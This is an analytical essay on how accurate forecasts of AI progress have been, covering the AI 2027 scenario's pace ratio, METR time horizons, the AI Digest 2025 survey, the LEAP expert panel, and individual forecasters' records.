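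Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the long-run danger from AI, and a clear difference in accuracy on the near-term questions would have given outsiders some reason to prefer one view. Without that difference, the short-term record supports trusting the superforecasters about as much as trusting the experts.

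Comparing individuals gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was significant. As a group, the best short-term forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

The tournament compared people's short-run accuracy with their opinions about the long run. The lack of correlation between the two doesn't show that short-run skill fails to carry over to long forecasts. Testing that would require knowing how accurate the long forecasts were, and none of those about 2100 has resolved. Skill could carry over and still produce no correlation if good forecasters disagree with one another about risk.

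A real relationship could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about ±0.15 (2/√169). Scores on 38 questions also reflect luck as well as skill, which multiplies any true correlation with skill by the square root of the share of the variation in scores that skill explains. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 and might be mistaken for chance.

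A more basic problem is that short-run questions may not separate the opposing views. Karger and colleagues found that people strongly convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Two people who agree about 2025 but disagree about 2100 will have identical records in 2025, so those records can't show which of them is right about 2100.

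Karger and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. But extreme long-range forecasts are not by themselves a sign of bias. Someone who expects danger only from systems far more capable than today's has good reason to make ordinary forecasts for three years ahead and alarming ones for eighty.

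On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and experts in the tournament were also more worried. Expecting faster progress is one reason to expect danger sooner, so this result gives the experts' long-run view some support. The support is slight because the questions were few and closely related, and a high score on a mathematics test is very different from a catastrophe.

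Sarma and colleagues propose holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording each forecaster's accuracy. More questions would reduce the role of luck and make it easier to tell who forecasts AI well over that period. The results would not show whether the same people's 30-year forecasts can be trusted, unless people with different long-run views disagreed about the milestones.

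The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score slightly better, at −0.01 to the experts' −0.09.

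## AI 2027, a scenario graded on its pace

Each tournament question concerned a single number or event, whereas *AI 2027* tells a connected story. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and it follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. The scenario rarely gives probabilities for its events, but it includes enough figures for test scores, computing power, revenue and research speed to calculate a pace ratio.

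In the story, OpenBrain trains models that are especially good at AI research, and each model speeds up work on the next. By the end of 2026, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. AI takes over all programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, or ability far beyond any human's, within the year. The authors call this last stretch the takeoff.

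Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the earlier scenario's accuracy as a reason to take the new one seriously, while admitting some misses. The 2021 scenario predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. Most of the measurable errors in *AI 2027* so far come from predicting events too early instead of too late.

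### From task length to a date

*AI 2027* based its dates partly on the METR time horizon. METR had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR also suggested that AI would transform the economy once it could do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the long-run trend reaches that length in 2030 and the faster recent trend reaches it in 2027.

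Such dates are very sensitive to the doubling time. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so each month added to the doubling time pushes the date back by more than seven months.

AI 2027 refined this calculation by using ranges from specialists and superforecasters instead of single values, and by allowing for a delay between building a system and releasing it. It also gave weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. People finish long projects by splitting them into stages, and an AI that learned to do this might handle a project of almost any length. The forecast's target was a "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good as the best human programmers, which is a higher bar than METR's.

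Nobody knew what METR time horizon a superhuman coder would have. One specialist's 80% interval ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two working years. The two ends are eight doublings apart, so choosing the higher one delays the forecast date by two years if the horizon doubles every three months and by almost five years if it doubles every seven.

The resulting distributions had their mode, or most likely year, around 2027, so the authors set the story then. The median, with even odds on either side, came later because the event could be delayed by decades but could not come much sooner. Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. The median of a METR researcher who helped with the estimate was October 2027, and three members of the forecasting company FutureSearch averaged January 2032.

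AI 2027 reaches a superhuman coder in about March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median was 44 months after publication, so events moving at 23/44, or 0.52 times, the scenario's speed would match his forecast. The equivalent pace ratios are 0.77 for the METR researcher and 0.28 for FutureSearch. If events move more slowly than the scenario, then the scenario was too fast, but its authors' forecasts may not have been.

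### The grading of February 2026

AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that tests whether models can fix real faults in published software, and one of the fastest-moving parts of the story. The best score was 72% when the story came out. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

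The ratio is the time the forecast allowed divided by the time taken. The authors gave only the two end points, so the simplest assumption is a straight line between them:

pace ratio = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

Progress on this test was about a fifth as fast as in the scenario. It still lagged at the end of the year, when the best score was 81%. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, the scenario's line passes 81% about two months after publication. Models took up to nine months to reach that score, so their pace was still only about 0.23 times the scenario's.

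Other quantities gave very different results. In the table, the ratios for SWE-bench and valuation come from this method, and the rest come from the authors' own grading.

| Quantity | In the story | What happened | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.33 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
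| METR time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | Between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Higher starting value | Lower starting value | 0.17 |

The METR time horizon has two ratios because the chart AI 2027 published in 2025 contained an error. The measured trend reached 0.66 of the pace shown in that chart and 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the model the chart was meant to plot. The higher ratio is a fairer test of the model, but 0.66 is the right ratio for anyone who planned around the chart.

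The ratio of 0.17 for research speed is also misleading, because a pace ratio doesn't distinguish a wrong starting value from a wrong growth rate. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. AI Futures Project later told a reader that the trial had led it to lower its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the start. One of the graders commented on the blog Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from this correction and little from slow growth.

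The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors instead averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. They reasoned that they were less unsure about the growth of computing power than about the abilities it would produce, and that abilities can be tracked directly. This is sensible, and it produced the less flattering result. But the same 15 outcomes can give anything from 58% to 84%, so graders should fix the weights before they see the outcomes.

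Most of the story's descriptive predictions also held up, by the authors' judgement. Companies sold AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and programming agents became much more independent. However, the authors overestimated the leader's advantage. They had expected OpenBrain to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they put the real gap at no more than two months. Some of the successes were easy; for example, the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the story appeared.

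In July 2026, after more data had come in, the authors raised the overall figure to about 75%. If 65% describes the nine months to the end of 2025 and 75% the fifteen months to July, the first half of 2026 must have run at about 90% of the story's pace:

(0.75 × 15 − 0.65 × 9) / 6 = 0.90

This is rough, because new data may also have changed some of the earlier grades. But it fits other evidence of faster progress in 2026, and it shows how a cumulative ratio can hide a recent change in speed.

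### What the ratio does to the date

The simplest way to update the story is to stretch its calendar. The takeoff runs from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace ratio gives new dates:

| Pace ratio | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
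| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The authors got the same result for 65%, but did not adopt it as their forecast because a pace ratio describes the past, and they expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow. They put the stretched dates into a model of AI progress and added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help with chip design, which would shorten the takeoff.

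Even these dates were not their personal forecasts, which drew on other evidence besides the grading. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

Relying on a single figure can also make progress look faster than the scenario. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 by October. thezvi reads this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, where AI speeds up research by that much only at the end of 2026. But METR attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

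### New inputs in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, the group had less confidence in the METR time horizon as a tool for forecasting dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They considered the old method weak because nobody knows what task length corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite length does, and because people disagree strongly about whether the time horizon's doublings will speed up.

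The group's own work shows how large the second problem is. When its 2025 model and its newer one are both tuned to match the scenario's pace, the 2025 model implies a METR time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026, while the newer one implies about a year.

The authors therefore added revenue and the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They prefer the speed-up because the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder is less uncertain. Their simple version assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

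months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Current speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Target | Automated Coder arrives |
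|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |

The choice of target hardly affects the forecast, which supports the authors' case for the method, but the doubling time affects it a great deal, and the evidence for that is thin. In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported a coding speed-up of 1.25 times in one round and 4 times seven months later, so the gain rose twelvefold, from 25% to 300%. The authors estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually strong model in the second survey. They argue that employees who exaggerate would not distort the trend unless they had begun to exaggerate more, but that may well have happened as enthusiasm for the tools grew. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly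 out of respect for colleagues who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

The current speed-up is uncertain too. A METR study published in February 2026 measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

In a survey OpenAI has since published, its researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep their best coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents then produce as much as 100 without them, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7. A target speed-up of 20 would correspond to giving up 95% of the team. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the survey covered 101 people. A hypothetical trade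 is a crude measure, but the implied speed-up is much closer to Kokotajlo's 2 than to the 4 in Anthropic's survey.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than it seems, because the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows.

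Kokotajlo's new median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland still gave a 10% chance to 2070 or later. They also re-graded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. If companies slow down more often, a grader will have to decide how much of any delay was voluntary.

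### Success on companies' own tasks

The pace ratio covers only the quantities that *AI 2027* predicted, many of which come from benchmarks. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared forecasts of this kind with records of AI agents' performance on real work at OpenAI and Google. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

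Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated that the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times too long.

For a rough check, we can use the rates at which OpenAI reported that agents completed research tasks unaided, given for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table come from drawing an S-shaped curve, of the kind METR uses, through those two points.

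| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at 50% success (from the curve) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at 80% success (from the curve) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's, though partly by luck. It requires extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, and if success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the result would have been 24 minutes. Both figures are far below nine hours, so Naam is right about the size of the gap.

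The task length agents could handle with 50% success doubled in about five months, only a little slower than the METR time horizon, which doubled in 131 days, but the length at 80% success barely changed. Agents finished many more long tasks but kept failing at some short ones.

The kind of work may explain much of this. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives other rates from the same report, including 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents remain poor at one kind of work regardless of length, short tasks of that kind will keep the 80% figure low even as agents routinely complete long tasks of other kinds.

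### How much of the gap was expected

The comparison is inexact because METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take. According to Naam, someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee and METR's assume a newcomer, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. METR also expects task lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work.

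OpenAI's figures have their own weaknesses. The company warned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Success rates rise if people learn which requests agents handle well, and fall if they start delegating harder ones. For the company's first report, in September, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in that report had needed at least one human intervention, so its success rates are not comparable with November's rates for unaided work.

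*AI 2027* anticipated a gap between METR's tests and real work. In 2025 it asked its forecasters whether task lengths in the tests would carry over to real life, and warned that the numbers applied mainly to coding. Lifland's range for the METR time horizon a superhuman coder would need went up to 1,200 years. He explained that a system might have to reach that length on METR's tests before it could handle real projects of a few months. Naam credits *AI 2027* with this caution.

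The authors had already set a high target to allow for the gap, so multiplying it by another 33 would count part of the gap twice. A constant 33-fold gap also amounts to only five doublings, which take 22 months at 131 days each. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for differences of this size, and puts more weight on the evidence that the gap is widening. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show whether the gap is widening.

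Whether the gap is widening depends on how reliable an agent has to be. A success rate of 50% may be enough for a programmer who can easily check the result and try again, but a company that wants to replace its programmers needs agents that seldom fail unnoticed. Extending OpenAI's two trends to one-month tasks, METR's original threshold, gives 2029 at 50% success and about 2041 at 80%. The later date is too fragile to serve as a forecast, because it would be 2032 if that one October figure were 33% instead of 35%.

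## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One-year forecasts with a shared deadline resolve quickly and leave no cases open. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran such a survey for 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the values of several measures on 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

AI Digest found most of the forecasters through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 gave 2042 for the same event.

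### Five benchmarks and one revenue figure

Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Revenue here is annualised, which means December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in published software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
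| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On every benchmark, the median forecast was much closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. The forecasters' uncertainty was also about right. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and an average of 81% of those ranges did across the five benchmarks.

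The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

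The forecast for Cybench missed by a wide margin partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the respondents' expected gain of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which halves the error. Some respondents also thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

Forecasters expected companies to score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified within the year, and the companies fell slightly short. The OSWorld result is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch raised the winning score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

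Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three resolved as "yes", for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025, after OpenAI changed its rating system, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question. Excluding that question improves the average to 0.14, which is fairly good.

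### Why revenue was harder

Forecasters expected half the revenue the companies earned, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. Some may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when revenue is growing. But of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

An outdated starting value explains more of the error. The survey showed respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year,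 while many respondents had extrapolated growth by a factor of two or three.

Benchmark scores also leave less room for error because they can't exceed 100%. Someone who underestimates progress on a nearly solved test is off by only a few points. Revenue has no such limit, and an error in the growth rate multiplies the whole forecast. Epoch adds that forecasters had less good data on AI's effects outside the laboratory than on test scores.

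The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an increasing rate. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), it tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The companies themselves also planned cautiously. Investor reports cited by Epoch AI show that OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic projected 4 times or less.

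Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI's effect on the economy. In an earlier Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, they underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated economic indicators to some extent. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated one social effect, expecting the share of Americans who name computers and technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2% by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

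Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers may pay a great deal for help with short tasks. Revenue rose faster than even this optimistic group expected, while Naam found that agents at OpenAI and Google still failed at tasks much shorter than benchmark trends implied they could do.

### Short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better. Those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

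People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores. That helped them where progress was faster than the median forecast and hurt them where it was slower. Staff at the AI Futures Project showed the same pattern. They did particularly well on Cybench, while the three named on the leaderboard did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress. Those three still ranked 10th, 16th and 41st.

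Much of the disagreement about dates is about what a high benchmark score means. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, who then expected AGI in about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that most valuable work requires abilities the benchmarks don't test.

AI Futures Project observed that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, so naively AI is on track for that date. The inference is weak, because respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well. The survey also included few real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040.

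### LEAP and its early misses

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a broader group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028 with new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 specialists gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

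Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to all but solve it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts' median: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
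| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The last of these forecasts became outdated the fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and almost reached the experts' figure, with more than seven months of the year left.

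The experts' next forecast looks even stranger. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours by mid-2030 implies a doubling time of almost three years, whereas METR had measured doublings every few months. The superforecasters' median for the same milestone was 2028.

The programming miss is less dramatic than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives GPT-5.2's score as 33%, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, and the sampling error is about 12 points.

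In October 2026, Todd compared groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted in six months took six to 18 months, a pace ratio between one third and 1. However, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both METR questions, so the order of the groups varies.

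His comparison also includes forecasts that are still open, which makes underestimates of progress easier to find. In the AI Digest survey, where every question had the same deadline, forecasters overestimated some benchmark results and underestimated others. Still, selection can't explain why experts predicted 2030 for results that arrived in 2025 or 2026. According to Todd, forecasters were right to expect little visible effect on GDP or employment so far.

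### The panel's date for AGI

In the spring 2026 survey, the institute also asked experts for a long-range forecast of AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists.

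If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it lowers the experts' chance by 2050 to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and moves the date by which they give it a 50% chance to about 2057. This calculation is rough because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

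Using the panel as the judge makes it possible to resolve questions about vague concepts, but it can also cause confusion. In its first surveys, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked respondents to predict what share of panellists would choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. Readers including the blogger titotal objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" thinks it has almost no chance of winning. The institute corrected the report.

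### Cotra's forecast and her second thoughts

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, came third in the AI Digest survey. But she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She was too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, which extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year from the record at the time, 154. The record had reached 162.5 by June, so this forecast looks good so far. Her median for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached her median by August.

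She forecast a METR time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with 4 hours and 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little in case the faster recent trend continued. Her 80th percentile was around 40 hours.

A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the real figure would exceed 100 hours by December. As further evidence, she noted that Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that AI agents had written browsers and compilers that would take a person weeks or months.

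She also suspected that very long tasks differ in kind from short ones because they are easier to divide. Several people can work on different parts of a month-long project at once, but they can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. If agents can reliably complete two-week tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, the METR time horizon could grow much faster than before. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

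METR's estimate was very uncertain, and its 95% interval began at 5.3 hours. With about 330 days left in the year, METR's three measured doubling times give these figures for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 39 hours | 17 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 69 hours | 30 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 157 hours | 69 hours |

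Starting from 12 hours, even the slowest trend passes her January median, so she was right to raise it. But reaching 100 hours would require both the central estimate and growth close to the fastest trend. A grader may be unable to score either forecast, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

She was about 80% confident that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference would accept. The Navier–Stokes proof in September makes that look wrong. She also gave a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by then, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Others told her this was high, but the February result persuaded her that it was about right.

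### Betting on the new trend or the old one

Many of Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier pace, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he concludes that he also gave too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up further.

The LEAP question about the METR time horizon shows how much this choice matters. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, and 5.8 hours if it doubled every 131 days. METR calculated both doubling times at 50% success, so they are only a rough guide to the 80% measure. Still, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 are close to the older 196-day trend, while Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to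 the newer 131-day trend.

The midpoint of the two forecasts is about 4.7 hours, which matches neither trend and hides the uncertainty about which one will hold. A forecaster who thinks the new trend has a 60% chance of continuing should put 60% of the probability around 5.8 hours and 40% around 3.7. If the two ranges barely overlap, the median falls near the 17th percentile of the higher one, because the lower range holds about 40% of the probability and reaching 50% takes another 10 of the higher range's 60 percentage points.

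The new trend is not always the better bet. A forecaster who extrapolated the rapid progress leading up to GPT-4 would have done badly during the flat year that followed. One exceptional model had produced much of that rise. A new trend deserves more weight when it appears in many models from several companies, as the faster pace after 2024 did.

### Extrapolating in odds

Todd's other lesson is about low scores. He had not fully appreciated that an improvement from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, and not to one from 10% to 12%. The reason is the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a score s, the odds of a correct answer are s/(1 − s), and the curve's formula becomes:

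ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

The benchmark's difficulty D and slope α are fixed, so if the model's capability C rises by the same amount every year, the odds grow by the same factor every year.

| Score now | Two points higher | Score doubled | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% | Impossible | 95% |

Doubling the score is a good approximation only while it is low, and odds work over the whole range.

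The LEAP forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro shows the difference. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or 6.7%, and the median expert expected 14% about a year later. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, from 0.071 to 0.163. Multiplying by the same factor each year for four more years would give odds of 4.4, or a score of 81%, at the end of 2030. Adding the same 7.3 points each year would give 43%. The experts forecast 33%, so they expected progress to slow sharply on both measures, but far more in odds.

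Extrapolating in odds rather than percentage points would not have made every forecast accurate. On FrontierMath, Epoch's measurements rose from about 19% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which tripled the odds. Another year at that rate would give 67%, hardly better than the 63% from adding the same number of percentage points. The actual score was 94% by September. Todd's advice about trends was more useful here, because progress had accelerated.

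Each benchmark also needs its own growth rate. During 2025, the odds rose about eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld but only about 3.5-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The method fails near the top of the scale if some questions are faulty, because even a perfect model would then score below 100%. An estimated 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems are flawed, according to separate analyses.

### What a hit rate can show

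The State of AI Report (2026) makes yearly predictions without giving probabilities. Of 69 predictions since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

Such a record can't be turned into a Brier score without the probability behind each prediction. With partial hits counted as failures, the score would be 0.25 if the forecasters had privately given every prediction a 50% chance, and 0.43 if they had given each one 90%. A low hit rate may reflect overconfidence or a deliberate choice of unlikely events.

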